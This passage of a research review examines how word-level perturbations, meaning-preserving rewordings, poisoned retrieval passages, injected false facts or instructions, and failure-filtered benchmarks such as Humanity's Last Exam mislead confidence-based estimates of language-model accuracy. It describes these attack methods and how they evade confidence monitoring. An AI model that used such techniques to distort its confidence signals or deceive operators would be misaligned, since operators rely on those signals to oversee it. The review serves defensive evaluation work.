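The Llama rows are harder to interpret because in three of the four, Llama did no better on the unaltered prompts than guessing, which gets half of such reviews right. In the fourth, accuracy fell by almost 20 points and AC by 3.

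### Attacks on the stated number

Obadinma and Zhu's main experiments target the confidence number that the model states. An automated search tried typing errors, synonyms, swapped words and deleted words, and kept the changes that lowered that number. A similarity check was meant to preserve the meaning of the text. The search used only the model's written output. The experiments used 200 questions from each of three sets: medical entrance exam questions (MedMCQA), questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer (StrategyQA).

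Swapping, replacing and deleting words in prompts lowered average confidence by 7.6 points across GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. Confidence fell on 42.5% of questions, by an average of 17.6 points, and did not fall on the rest. For GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, the average drop was between 4 and 7 points.

The models were more vulnerable to changes in the operator's instructions than to changes in the questions. When Llama-3-8B reasoned before answering StrategyQA questions, changing words in the instructions cut its average confidence from 92.4% to 51.8%. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Adding a string of 20 words to the instructions lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by up to 29.5 points, but similar strings lowered GPT-3.5's by only 1.6 points on average. A more natural-sounding version was more effective against GPT-3.5, lowering its confidence by up to 16.7 points.

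These attacks also changed many answers, although their stated aim was to lower confidence. The word-swapping attack changed 42% of the answers that had been right and 74% of those that had been wrong. In a few conditions it changed every right answer. This 100% figure, which the paper repeats in its summary of contributions, probably rests on very few answers. When Llama-3-8B reasoned before answering TruthfulQA questions, the four attacks changed 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 100% of its right answers. These are all multiples of one seventh, and the corresponding percentages for wrong answers fit a total of 193. So the model seems to have been right on only 7 of 200 questions, far below chance, which suggests a problem with how its answers were extracted.

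### Helpful drops and false alarms

In these experiments, confidence fell both on wrong answers, which helps an operator, and on right answers, which causes false alarms. The synonym attack lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence on TruthfulQA by an average of 19.3 points, but by only 0.2 points for answers that stayed the same. Most of the lost confidence was therefore on answers that the attack had changed.

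In another version of the experiment, the search had to leave every answer unchanged. Accuracy couldn't change, so the whole drop in AC was a false alarm. The drop averaged 5.0 points for GPT-3.5 and 9.2 for Llama-3-8B. GPT-3.5's largest drop, from 84.0% to 65.6%, came on StrategyQA when it was asked for a confidence score at every step. Asking for a score at every step generally made models less overconfident, but it also made their confidence easier to lower.

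Lowering an overconfident model's confidence can improve the accuracy estimate. Llama-3-70B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 14 of 24 comparisons after an attack, while GPT-4o's rose in 16 of 24.

### Models seldom state low confidence

The stated confidence of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B rarely fell below 50%, even under attack. Obadinma and Zhu also removed words from the questions one at a time, starting with the most important. As they removed more words, the answers changed more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone.

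If a model never states a confidence below 50%, average confidence (AC) can't drop below 50% even when every answer is wrong. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) does poorly when scores take only a few distinct values, so it would probably do poorly here too, because by far the most common stated confidence was 95%.

Obadinma and Zhu did not build attacks to raise confidence because they thought it was already too high to rise much further. Wrong answers at ordinary confidence are enough to make AC's estimate wrong, but one of their side experiments also raised stated confidence just by adding the sentence "I'm 100% Confident" to the user's question. When GPT-3.5 gave a confidence number for every step, the average rose from 69.1% to 97.4%.

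The shares of changed answers are consistent with the model having answered 129 of 200 questions correctly beforehand and at most 136 afterwards. AC would therefore have overestimated accuracy by about 5 points beforehand and by at least 29 points afterwards. Putting the same sentence in the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, raised confidence by only about a point. Asking for a low score in the user's question also worked, cutting GPT-3.5's average to 32% when it answered immediately.

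A model's stated confidence can shift without any attacker. Obadinma and Zhu tried a defence in which a second model rewrites each prompt before it reaches the first. On StrategyQA, rewriting harmless prompts raised Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 24.8 points.

### When stated and token-level confidence disagree

An operator with access to token probabilities could use them instead of the model's stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu compared the two measures for Llama-3-8B when it answered immediately, and concluded that attacks widen the mismatch between them. The correlation between the two was already weak or negative in most cases before the attacks, and it fell in only 7 of 12 comparisons. However, their averages sometimes moved in opposite directions under attack.

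The table shows this for the typing-error attack. Its accuracy figures are reconstructed from the shares of right and wrong answers that changed. The lower figure is the accuracy if none of the wrong answers that changed became right, and the higher figure is the accuracy if all of them did.

| Question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AC, stated | AC, token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63 | 17 to 50 | 87.2 → 80.9 | 94.0 → 92.6 |
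| MedMCQA | 44 | 11 to 56 | 87.6 → 83.3 | 85.5 → 79.2 |
| StrategyQA | 65 | 18.5 to 46 | 43.2 → 20.3 | 92.3 → 95.7 |

*All figures in percent; arrows run from before the attack to after it.*

On StrategyQA, accuracy fell by at least 19 points while token-level AC rose by more than 3, so an operator relying on token probabilities would have seen a slight improvement. Stated confidence would have shown a collapse, but the estimate based on it was already about 22 points too low before the attack. These results come from one small model under one attack, and the attacker wasn't trying to influence token probabilities.

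Zeng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Uncertainty is Fragile* that attackers can also distort a model's confidence by tampering with its training data.

### Rewording that keeps the meaning

A similarity check like Obadinma and Zhu's doesn't guarantee that an altered question still has the same right answer. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *SECA* that "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" is very similar to the same question about 24 = 3p, which has a different answer. They set a stricter condition, requiring the altered question to mean the same as the original and read like something a person would write.

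The method uses one language model to suggest rewordings and another to reject those that change the meaning. The search then favours rewordings that raise the target model's probability for a particular wrong option. The experiment started with 347 multiple-choice questions on which all seven target models favoured the right option. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and gave a false or unfaithful explanation at least once in 30 tries.

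On a subset of these questions, rewording raised the success rate from 48% to 80% for Llama-3-3B, from 64% to 81% for Llama-3-8B and from 10% to 37% for Qwen-2.5-7B. For GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, the rate with the original wording was below 10% in most subjects, and rewording raised it by at least 20 percentage points in most of them. The successful questions tended to be longer and use a wider vocabulary. Some rewordings may have changed the meaning of the question, because two human annotators disagreed with the checking model on 23% and 32% of the rewordings it had accepted.

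One failure in 30 tries is a weak test of whether an error would mislead an accuracy estimate. If every question had the same chance of failing, an 80% attack success rate would mean that the model failed on about 5% of tries. The true rate is higher if failures cluster on certain questions. With the original wording, Llama-3-3B failed at least once in 30 tries on 63% of the mathematics questions, but in a single try it failed on 9%. A question that fails once in 30 tries has little effect on accuracy, and the other 29 answers still agree on the right option.

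Liang and colleagues measured the probability of the wrong option, which is close to a measure of confidence, and found that it rose. As with perturbed images, AC would fall while the model's probability was split between two options and recover once most of it was on the wrong one. The success rates don't show how many questions reached that second stage.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) used a setting closer to a customer-service assistant, in which the model answers from documents supplied with the question. The attacker could reword the question but not change the documents. The models always gave their most likely answer, so a successful attack made the standard answer worse, which is a more serious failure than one bad answer in 30.

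The table gives results for commercial models under an adapted version of SECA that uses only the model's written answers. Each figure is the share of initially faithful answers that stopped matching the documents.

| Model | Financial documents | General topics | Deliberately false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0 | 14.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3 | 10.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0 | 24.0 | 70.3 |
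| GPT-5-nano | 25.0 | 22.0 | 52.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 57.1 |

*All figures in percent.*

The last column is weaker evidence of lost accuracy than the first two, because an answer that departs from a false document may well be true. Even in the first two columns, some failures would be easy to notice. About 23% of the failures in the commercial models involved a refusal, a hedge or a claim that the documents didn't contain enough information, and an operator can count such replies without knowing the right answers. Faulty reasoning was more common, at 29 to 36%, and leaves no such obvious sign.

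Sharma and colleagues don't report a measure of confidence in their main results, so we can only calculate what would happen if confidence stayed the same. GPT-5-mini was faithful on 94% of the financial questions before the attack. Losing a quarter of those answers to the attack leaves about 70%. If AC had been accurate beforehand and didn't change, it would be about 23 points too high on the reworded questions, or a little over two points too high across all traffic if reworded questions made up a tenth of it.

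All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the success rates may not carry over to current systems. Sharma and colleagues leave larger reasoning models to future work.

### No direct test of the estimators

No one appears to have published an experiment that optimises inputs to mislead a label-free estimate of a language model's accuracy. Obadinma and Zhu searched for prompts that lower a model's confidence and found that some also changed its answers. Liang and colleagues searched for prompts that produce wrong answers, but did not check an accuracy estimate. A direct test would look for questions that the model gets wrong while the estimator's score stays high, mix them with ordinary queries in known proportions, and compare the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy.

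Such a test could give different results for different estimators. Stated confidence looks easy to manipulate, since one added sentence raised it by 28 points. Entropy Sentinel may be harder to mislead, because it combines measurements from every token of an answer, and a crafted question would have to keep all of them looking normal. Nobody has shown that it would resist such an attack, however, and the StrategyQA result shows that token probabilities can rise while accuracy falls even when the attacker has a different goal.

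## Experiments with false passages in the prompt

A language model can read a document correctly and still give a wrong answer if the document is false. Suppose a company's help article says that customers have 30 days to return a purchase, and an attacker changes the figure to 90. When a customer asks about returns, the company's AI assistant answers "90 days" with high confidence. That confidence is justified as an estimate of whether the answer matches the article, but the operator needs to know whether the answer is true.

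Many assistants work from documents this way, using a technique called retrieval. A search component finds documents related to the question, the system puts passages from them into the prompt, and the model answers from those passages. Retrieval gives the model recent or private information, but it also lets an attacker change the answers without changing the questions, unlike in a rewording attack.

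In most experiments, false passages in the prompt leave a model's confidence about the same or raise it, but one study concludes that attacks make models noticeably less certain. None of the experiments tested an accuracy estimator, although one provides enough figures to calculate the accuracy that average confidence (AC) would have estimated.

### Confident answers from false documents

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked three open models the same questions with no passage, with a correct passage and with a misleading one. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the misleading passages. Each model answered each question 15 times under each condition.

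The models most often got nearly all 15 answers right when given correct passages and nearly all wrong when given misleading ones. Zhou and colleagues then examined questions that a model had mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong after reading a misleading passage. Although the passages contradicted the models' earlier answers, uncertainty stayed low in all three models and fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

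Their measure of uncertainty is unusual. For each token, it takes the $K$ largest logits, $a_1$ to $a_K$, and computes

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)} .$$

The analysis then averages only the lowest of these scores, so it describes the parts of the answer where the model was most certain. The score also depends on the overall size of the logits, while token probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Two logits of 10 and 8 give a score of 0.10, and logits of 20 and 18 give 0.05, but the probabilities are 88% and 12% in both cases. A fall in this score therefore doesn't prove that an AC estimate based on token probabilities would rise.

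Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measured token probabilities directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B five retrieved documents per question, then attacked it by replacing two of them with false ones. The mean token probability rose and varied less. The model's ten sampled answers to each question also became more alike, so an operator who used agreement between samples to check the token probabilities would have found nothing wrong. The experiment covers only one model, and the paper plots these results without giving the numbers.

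*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measured how often passages in the prompt override a model's own knowledge. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions about common misconceptions, first without passages and then with three in the prompt. The override rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong with the passages.

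| False passages out of three | Override rate, GPT-4o | Override rate, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.378 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 0.419 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.459 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0.568 | 0.563 |

The rates of about 0.57 in the last row overstate the effect of the false passages, because genuine Wikipedia passages also turned about four in ten correct answers into wrong ones. Of the 74 questions GPT-4o had answered correctly without passages, it got 28 wrong with three genuine passages and 42 wrong with three false ones, a difference of 14.

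The wording of the wrong answers changed more sharply. Yigit-Sert rated each answer 0 if it hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive. Confidence inflation is the average rating of wrong answers given with false passages minus the average for wrong answers given with genuine ones. With three false passages, it was 1.607 for GPT-4o and 1.591 for Llama. Since no rating can exceed 2, the wrong answers given with genuine passages must have averaged about 0.4 or less, so most of them hedged.

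This makes the damage worse than 14 extra errors would suggest, because an operator can spot hedged replies but not assertive wrong answers. However, the ratings are one person's judgment of tone, and Yigit-Sert did not publish ratings for right answers, so we can't estimate accuracy from them.

### What average confidence would have shown

In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) tested an assistant on 150 questions about UK building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The attacker could add documents to the index the assistant searches, but couldn't change the existing documents or the model. For half the questions, the attacker added five passages per question that stated a wrong value.

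A DeepSeek model answered every question three times on the original index and three times on the poisoned one, rating its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. These ratings were converted to probabilities, with 1 as 0% and 5 as 100%, and compared with whether the answers were right.

| | Original index | Poisoned index |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored | 427 | 429 |
| Share rated 5 | 95% | 75% |
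| Accuracy of answers rated 5 | 91.4% | 61.6% |
| ECE | 0.104 | 0.309 |
| AUROC | 0.650 | 0.489 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.205 (95% interval 0.129 to 0.284). The AUROC fell by 0.161 (interval 0.043 to 0.285), leaving the ratings no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

AC is the mean of the converted ratings. On the original index, the model rated 405 answers 5, 18 answers 4 and 4 answers 3. On the poisoned index, the counts were 323, 98 and 8. This gives

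$$\text{AC}_{\text{original}} = \frac{405 + 18 \times 0.75 + 4 \times 0.5}{427} = 0.985, \qquad \text{AC}_{\text{poisoned}} = \frac{323 + 98 \times 0.75 + 8 \times 0.5}{429} = 0.934 .$$

Confidence exceeded accuracy at every rating level, so the ECE equals the amount by which AC overestimated accuracy. Subtracting the ECE from AC gives true accuracies of about 88% and 62%.

| | Original index | Poisoned index | Change |
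|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 88 | 62 | −26 |
| AC | 98 | 93 | −5 |
| Difference of confidences (DoC) | 88 | 83 | −5 |
| Share of answers rated 5 | 95 | 75 | −20 |

*Percentages, and changes in percentage points, calculated from He's figures and rounded.*

AC showed only about a fifth of the true fall in accuracy. DoC corrected for the model's usual overconfidence, but its estimate was still about 20 points too high on the poisoned index.

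The ratings take too few values to fit a threshold exactly, so the share of answers rated 5 is the closest available version of average thresholded confidence (ATC). On the poisoned index, it overestimated accuracy by 13 points, but it also fell by 20 points, which would have set off most alarms. Averaging the ratings hid most of this evidence that something had changed. The ratings still didn't show which answers were wrong, since about 65% of the answers rated below 5 were right, slightly more than among those rated 5.

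The attacker in He's experiment targeted half of all questions. If the attacker had targeted a tenth of them and the effects had shrunk in proportion, accuracy would have fallen by about 5 points, AC by 1 and the share rated 5 by 4. An operator could easily mistake the last two changes for ordinary variation.

The results for the targeted questions alone are much worse. The model gave 134 of these answers a rating of 5, and only 12% of those were right, compared with about 97% of the answers rated 5 on the other questions. The AUROC was 0.188, so wrong answers tended to have higher ratings than right ones. A likely reason is that the genuine passages were usually still in the prompt. A model that gives the right value despite a contradictory passage has a reason to lower its rating, while a model that simply adopts the false value does not. In another of He's attacks, the share of right answers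 that mentioned conflicting sources rose from zero to 9.4%.

The true fall in accuracy may have been larger than He measured, because the scoring counted an answer as correct if it contained the required values, even if it also said that they were out of date. In a small separate test, He added invented amendment notices to the index. All 18 answers repeated the notices, and the scoring marked many of them as correct.

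### A blunt instruction and a false fact

In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) report that attacks raise uncertainty enough for it to serve as a warning. They studied a man-in-the-middle attacker, who intercepts a question on its way to the model and adds text to it. They tested seven models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without an attack, so accuracy before the attack was 100% by design.

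The attacker added to the prompt an instruction to answer wrongly, a false statement about the subject, or an unrelated fact. On average, the instruction made 55.3% of answers wrong, the false statement 42.9% and the unrelated fact 26.3%. Fastowski and colleagues recorded the average token probability, the entropy, and the perplexity, which is 1 when every token has a probability of 1 and rises as those probabilities fall.

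The table shows the results for four of the models on Natural Questions.

| Model | Token probability, no attack | Accuracy, instruction | Token probability, instruction | Accuracy, false fact | Token probability, false fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 46.9% | 0.69 | 42.4% | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.88 | 56.7% | 0.66 | 53.6% | 0.87 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.93 | 13.1% | 0.80 | 29.8% | 0.92 |
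| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.91 | 43.9% | 0.76 | 29.1% | 0.92 |

The instruction made the models less certain. For Mistral-7B, entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.78 and perplexity from 1.19 to 1.66. The false fact reduced that model's accuracy slightly more, but entropy and perplexity fell a little, to 0.30 and 1.16. On HotpotQA, a false fact cut Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy to 31.4% while its average token probability rose from 0.87 to 0.91. An AC estimate based on token probabilities would have risen by 4 points as accuracy fell by 69.

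The difference between the two attacks makes sense because thousands of names would be wrong answers to "Who won this prize?" A model asked for a wrong answer therefore spreads its probability over many names, while a false statement gives it one name to copy.

A drop in confidence can reveal an attack, but even the instruction, which lowered confidence the most, left AC much too high. Llama-2-13B's average token probability was 0.80, but it answered only 13.1% of the questions correctly. The error of AC is $q(c - a)$, so if a tenth of the traffic carried this instruction, AC would be 6.7 points too high.

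Fastowski and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise attacked questions using the three uncertainty measures. The average AUROC was 0.948 for the instruction, 0.867 for the false fact and 0.89 for the unrelated fact. The result for the false fact is surprising, because that attack barely changed the average values of the measures. The classifiers may have detected combinations of small changes in individual answers, including unusually low uncertainty. But they were trained on labelled examples of the same attack on the same model, which an operator facing a new attack wouldn't have. A classifier trained to detect all three attacks did worse than the specialised ones.

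Tools that inspect the passages have the same difficulty. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a tool that checks passages before the model answers. The tool reliably detected inserted instructions, with an F1 score (which reflects both misses and false alarms) of 96.8%, but it almost never caught small edits to genuine passages. Adjusting the detection threshold didn't help, because recognising such an edit requires knowledge from outside the passage.

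### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from treating instructions and plausible falsehoods as one kind of attack. Fastowski and colleagues write that attacks raise uncertainty, but most of the increase comes from the instruction. Their results for false facts are close to those of the other studies. The studies still disagree, though less, about whether a plausible false passage raises confidence, leaves it unchanged or lowers it slightly.

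One possible explanation is how strongly the passage conflicts with what the model learned in training. Zhou and colleagues, Yigit-Sert, and Fastowski and colleagues all focused on questions the model could answer correctly without help, which should maximize the conflict, but confidence mostly stayed high. Larger models kept their correct answers more often despite the false statements. GPT-4o did so on 75 to 93% of questions, depending on the question set, and Phi-3.5-mini on only about 30%.

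The instructions in the prompt may also affect how much doubt a model expresses. Zhou and colleagues told their models to answer strictly from the passages, so a model that follows this instruction has little reason to express doubt about them. Yigit-Sert's prompt instructed the model to choose the most reliable information when passages conflicted. Fastowski and colleagues gave no such guidance.

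A false passage can also conflict with a correct one in the same prompt. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with two open models that stated their own confidence. When the prompt contained only a correct passage, the ECE was about 0.1. Adding two false passages raised it to between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the model and the order of the passages. The models usually settled on one of the competing answers, and their average stated confidence stayed about the same.

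False passages made the model's confidence less reliable than irrelevant ones did. With only irrelevant passages in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.273 and an AUROC of 0.738. With only false ones, the ECE was 0.777 and the AUROC was 0.416, slightly worse than guessing. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that without a helpful passage, accuracy generally fell and confidence became more spread out. An estimator can therefore detect some search failures, because the model has no answer to copy, but a false passage that answers the question removes this signal.

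The type of confidence measured probably explains some of the remaining differences. Token probability depends on how predictable the words are, and a value copied from a passage is predictable whether or not it is true. Kim and Kang's experiment showed how much context can change this score even when the answer stays the same. A stated rating could in principle reflect a conflict between sources. Ratings did fall a little under attack in He's experiment, but they hardly changed in the one by Liu and colleagues. None of these experiments compared token probabilities and stated confidence on the same poisoned answers, so the difference could also come from the models or the questions.

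Confidence measures can fail when a model uses retrieved documents, even without an attacker. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out five conditions that a sound measure should meet when the prompt includes such documents, in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*. No existing method they tested met all five, and they conclude that current methods can't reliably estimate whether answers based on retrieved documents are correct.

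The studies also differ in how much data supports them. Fastowski and colleagues have the broadest evidence on token probabilities, with seven models and three question sets. Yigit-Sert's finding of inflated confidence is based on comparing 28 wrong answers with 42 for GPT-4o, and even fewer for Llama. The 429 scored answers in He's experiment come from 150 questions asked three times, so they are not independent, but the intervals allow for this and still exclude zero. That experiment also used a DeepSeek model from 2026, while the other attack experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is not confined to older models.

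## Question sets built to make models fail

A model can give a confident wrong answer even if nobody has altered the question or tampered with the documents behind it. Researchers who want a hard test often write questions while watching which ones a model gets wrong, or collect many and keep only those that models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 2.7% of its 2,500 questions correctly, and the model's published calibration error implies an average stated confidence of more than 80%. An accuracy estimate based on average confidence (AC) would have been roughly 80 to 90 percentage points too high.

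Part of such a gap comes from the model's overconfidence. The rest comes from the choice of questions and would appear even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

### How researchers make these sets

In 2017, Jia and Liang took passages from SQuAD, a reading test, and added a sentence to the end of each that resembled the question but left the right answer unchanged. Suppose a passage says that a bridge in Leeds opened in 1874, and the question asks when the Leeds bridge opened. The added sentence might say that a bridge in Derby opened in 1902. Most readers would ignore it, but a model that relies on matching words may answer "1902".

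Other researchers have people write questions while testing them against a live model. AdversarialQA used this approach for reading tests, and *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used it for quiz questions. Each *GRACE* question gives at least five clues to the same answer, ordered from hardest to easiest. After every sentence, the writers saw GPT-3.5's guess and how confident it was. They had to keep the guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, and the instructions encouraged clues that led to confident wrong guesses. One question begins with obscure clues about several paintings and ends by asking which portraits a Dutch artist made of himself with a bandaged ear. GPT-4o interrupted early with "Rodin statues", while a human team waited and correctly answered "Van Gogh self-portraits".

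TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. One asks what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass harmlessly through the body, but a model trained on text that repeats folklore may answer that they grow in your stomach.

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), nearly 1,000 academics and other experts submitted questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Phan and colleagues first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question passed only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers cut these to 2,500. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. OpenAI also favoured questions that a strong model got wrong when it built SimpleQA,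 a set of short factual questions released in 2024. Phan and colleagues used SimpleQA's method of asking models for their confidence.

### What selection does on its own

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, 500 with confidence 0.9 and 500 with confidence 0.6. It gets 50 of the first group wrong and 200 of the second. Someone then keeps only those 250 questions. If the model repeats its answers, its accuracy on the new set is zero, but its mean confidence is

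$$\frac{50 \times 0.9 + 200 \times 0.6}{250} = 0.66 .$$

AC is 66 points too high, although the model hasn't changed. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) does about as badly. The confidences take only two values, so no threshold fits exactly, but the operator could count a random half of the 0.6 answers as below the threshold. ATC would then correctly estimate 75% accuracy on the original questions, but it would also estimate 60% on the 250 failures.

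For any calibrated model with mean confidence $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ on the original questions, the mean confidence of the wrong answers is

$$E[c \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{E[c(1-c)]}{E[1-c]} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu} .$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.75 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.0225, so keeping only the failures lowers AC by 9 points and accuracy by 75. If the model had given every answer a confidence of 0.75, AC wouldn't have fallen. AC would fall to zero only if the original confidences had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones.

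The effect is weaker for a model that played no part in the selection. Suppose a second calibrated model has the same confidence as the first on every question, but its mistakes are otherwise independent of the first model's. It correctly answers 45 of the 50 high-confidence questions and 120 of the other 200. Its accuracy is 66%, which exactly matches the AC estimate.

Real models share some of their mistakes. Suppose that on a random half of all the questions, the second model is right exactly when the first one is, and on the other half its results are independent of the first model's. Its accuracy on the selected questions is then 33%, and AC is 33 points too high. If the two models' results are linked in this way on a fraction $s$ of the questions, the error is $0.66\,s$.

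The same formula applies when the first model answers again with some randomness, but $s$ now describes how often the model repeats its own result. Phan and colleagues say this kind of randomness is why models score slightly above zero on HLE despite the filter.

Filtering against several models restores most of the effect. If three more models must also fail, and the same half of the questions is tied for all of them, all 125 tied questions stay in the set but only about 6 of the other 125 do. A fifth model, not used for filtering, would get about 3% right, with a mean confidence of about 66%. A set filtered this way is hard even for new models, to the extent that they share the old models' mistakes.

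### Distracting sentences and common misconceptions

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, tested how well confidence identifies errors on Jia and Liang's altered passages. They trained a small classifier to predict whether each answer from a reading model was right. One version used the model's probabilities, how much these varied when random parts of the network were switched off, and the lengths of the passage and answer. Another version also used the network's internal representation of the question, the passage and a paraphrase of the passage.

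| Test questions | AUROC, confidence and length | AUROC, with question and passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, SQuAD and HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary, SQuAD and Natural Questions | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Distracting sentences, classifier trained on similar cases | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Distracting sentences, classifier trained on ordinary questions | 0.52 | 0.55 |

With distracting sentences, the confidence-based classifier was barely better than guessing, even when its training data contained the same kind of altered passage. Adding information about the question and passage helped, but mostly when the classifier had been trained on labelled examples of the alteration. The last row corresponds to an operator who fits an estimator on ordinary traffic. These results are for a small reading model from several generations ago. They are also rankings, so they don't show how far average confidence exceeded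 accuracy.

TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, shows that a question set can become less difficult for newer models. *Cycles of Thought* (Becker and Soatto, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 answered 54% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, compared with 79% on a set of common-sense questions. GPT-4 scored 85% on TruthfulQA and 84% on the common-sense questions, so the misconceptions no longer caused it extra difficulty.

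In Obadinma and Zhu's experiments with Llama-3-8B, AC overestimated accuracy on TruthfulQA by 24 points even before any attack. It overestimated accuracy by about 44 points on medical exam questions, which weren't designed around misconceptions. With a small, overconfident model, an ordinary hard exam can distort the estimate as much as an adversarial set.

### GRACE and human quiz players

GRACE contains 243 questions with a total of 1,236 clue sentences. Sung and colleagues asked six models for an answer after every clue and compared two measures of confidence, the number the model stated and the average probability of its tokens. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the upper limit on AC's error.

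| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.224 | 0.353 |
| GPT-4 | 0.259 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.392 | 0.339 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.570 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.693 | 0.397 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.784 | 0.677 |

AC based on stated confidence was at most 22 points from the true accuracy for GPT-4o, but could have been off by as much as 78 points for Mistral-7B. Most of the error was probably overconfidence, since even GPT-4 and GPT-4o were wrong more than half the time until they had seen at least 90% of the clues. Stated confidence had a smaller error than token probability for GPT-4o, but almost twice the error for Llama-3.1-8B.

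These scores include answers given when only the hardest clues were available. They measure whether a model can detect that it does not yet have enough information to answer, which is a stricter test than answering complete questions.

Questions written to make models fail become easier for newer models. Like GRACE, the earlier quiz set TrickMe (2019) was written by people trying to fool models. GPT-4 answers 80% of TrickMe's questions correctly after seeing only 60% of the clues, and models are two to four times as accurate on it as on GRACE.

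Human players give some idea of how much of the miscalibration was avoidable. In 93 live matches, 17 human teams played one another and three of the models. Any team could interrupt the clues to answer, but lost points if it was wrong. For most of each question, the best models were more accurate than three quarters of the human players, but most human teams were better at deciding when to interrupt. In a separate survey of fifteen players, people who had the right answer interrupted more than half the time on most questions, while models did so less than 45% of the time. Models were also generally more likely than people to interrupt with a wrong answer. So the questions contained enough information for a person to judge when to wait, and the models failed to use it.

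The best models have since matched one human tester on a different kind of test. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models and the tester a mixture of mathematics, spatial puzzles, word lookups and unknowable questions. Two models and the human had the best Brier scores, between 0.102 and 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for random guessing with matching confidence.

### Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

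Models taking HLE state a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer. Phan and colleagues then calculate a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. They group answers with similar confidence, square the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, average the squares and take the square root. This differs from the ECE, but it still limits the error of AC. If a model is overconfident in every group,

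$$\text{RMS}^2 \;\le\; \text{AC} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \text{RMS} .$$

The lower limit holds because gaps are at most 1, so squaring them never makes them larger. GPT-4o's RMS error was 0.89, whose square is 0.79, so AC was between 79 and 89 points too high.

The table applies these limits to the January 2025 launch results and to two *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboards, Scale AI's from August 2025 and Scale Labs' from November 2026.

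| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Range for AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, January 2025 | 2.7 | 89 | 82–92 |
| o1, January 2025 | 8.0 | 83 | 77–91 |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 13.4 | 80 | 77–93 |
| Highest score, August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 50–75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | 36.2 | 47 | 58–83 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 2026 | 44.3 | 38 | 59–82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | 46.4 | 51 | 72–97 |
| Second-highest score, November 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 51–67 |
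| Highest score, November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 70–94 |

*All figures in percent. The AC ranges are calculated and assume overconfidence at every level; o3-mini answered only the text questions.*

The gap has narrowed. Every model at launch had a calibration error of at least 73%, while the best-scoring models of 2026 have errors between 20% and 51%.

Higher accuracy could explain much of this improvement. If a model gets 55% of its answers right, AC can overestimate its accuracy by at most 45 points. The top model would have the same 39% calibration error if it stated about 94% confidence every time. The second-highest scorer must have become more cautious, because its average confidence can't be above 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has almost the same accuracy but a calibration error of 51%, so an operator can't assume that a high-scoring model's confidence is reliable.

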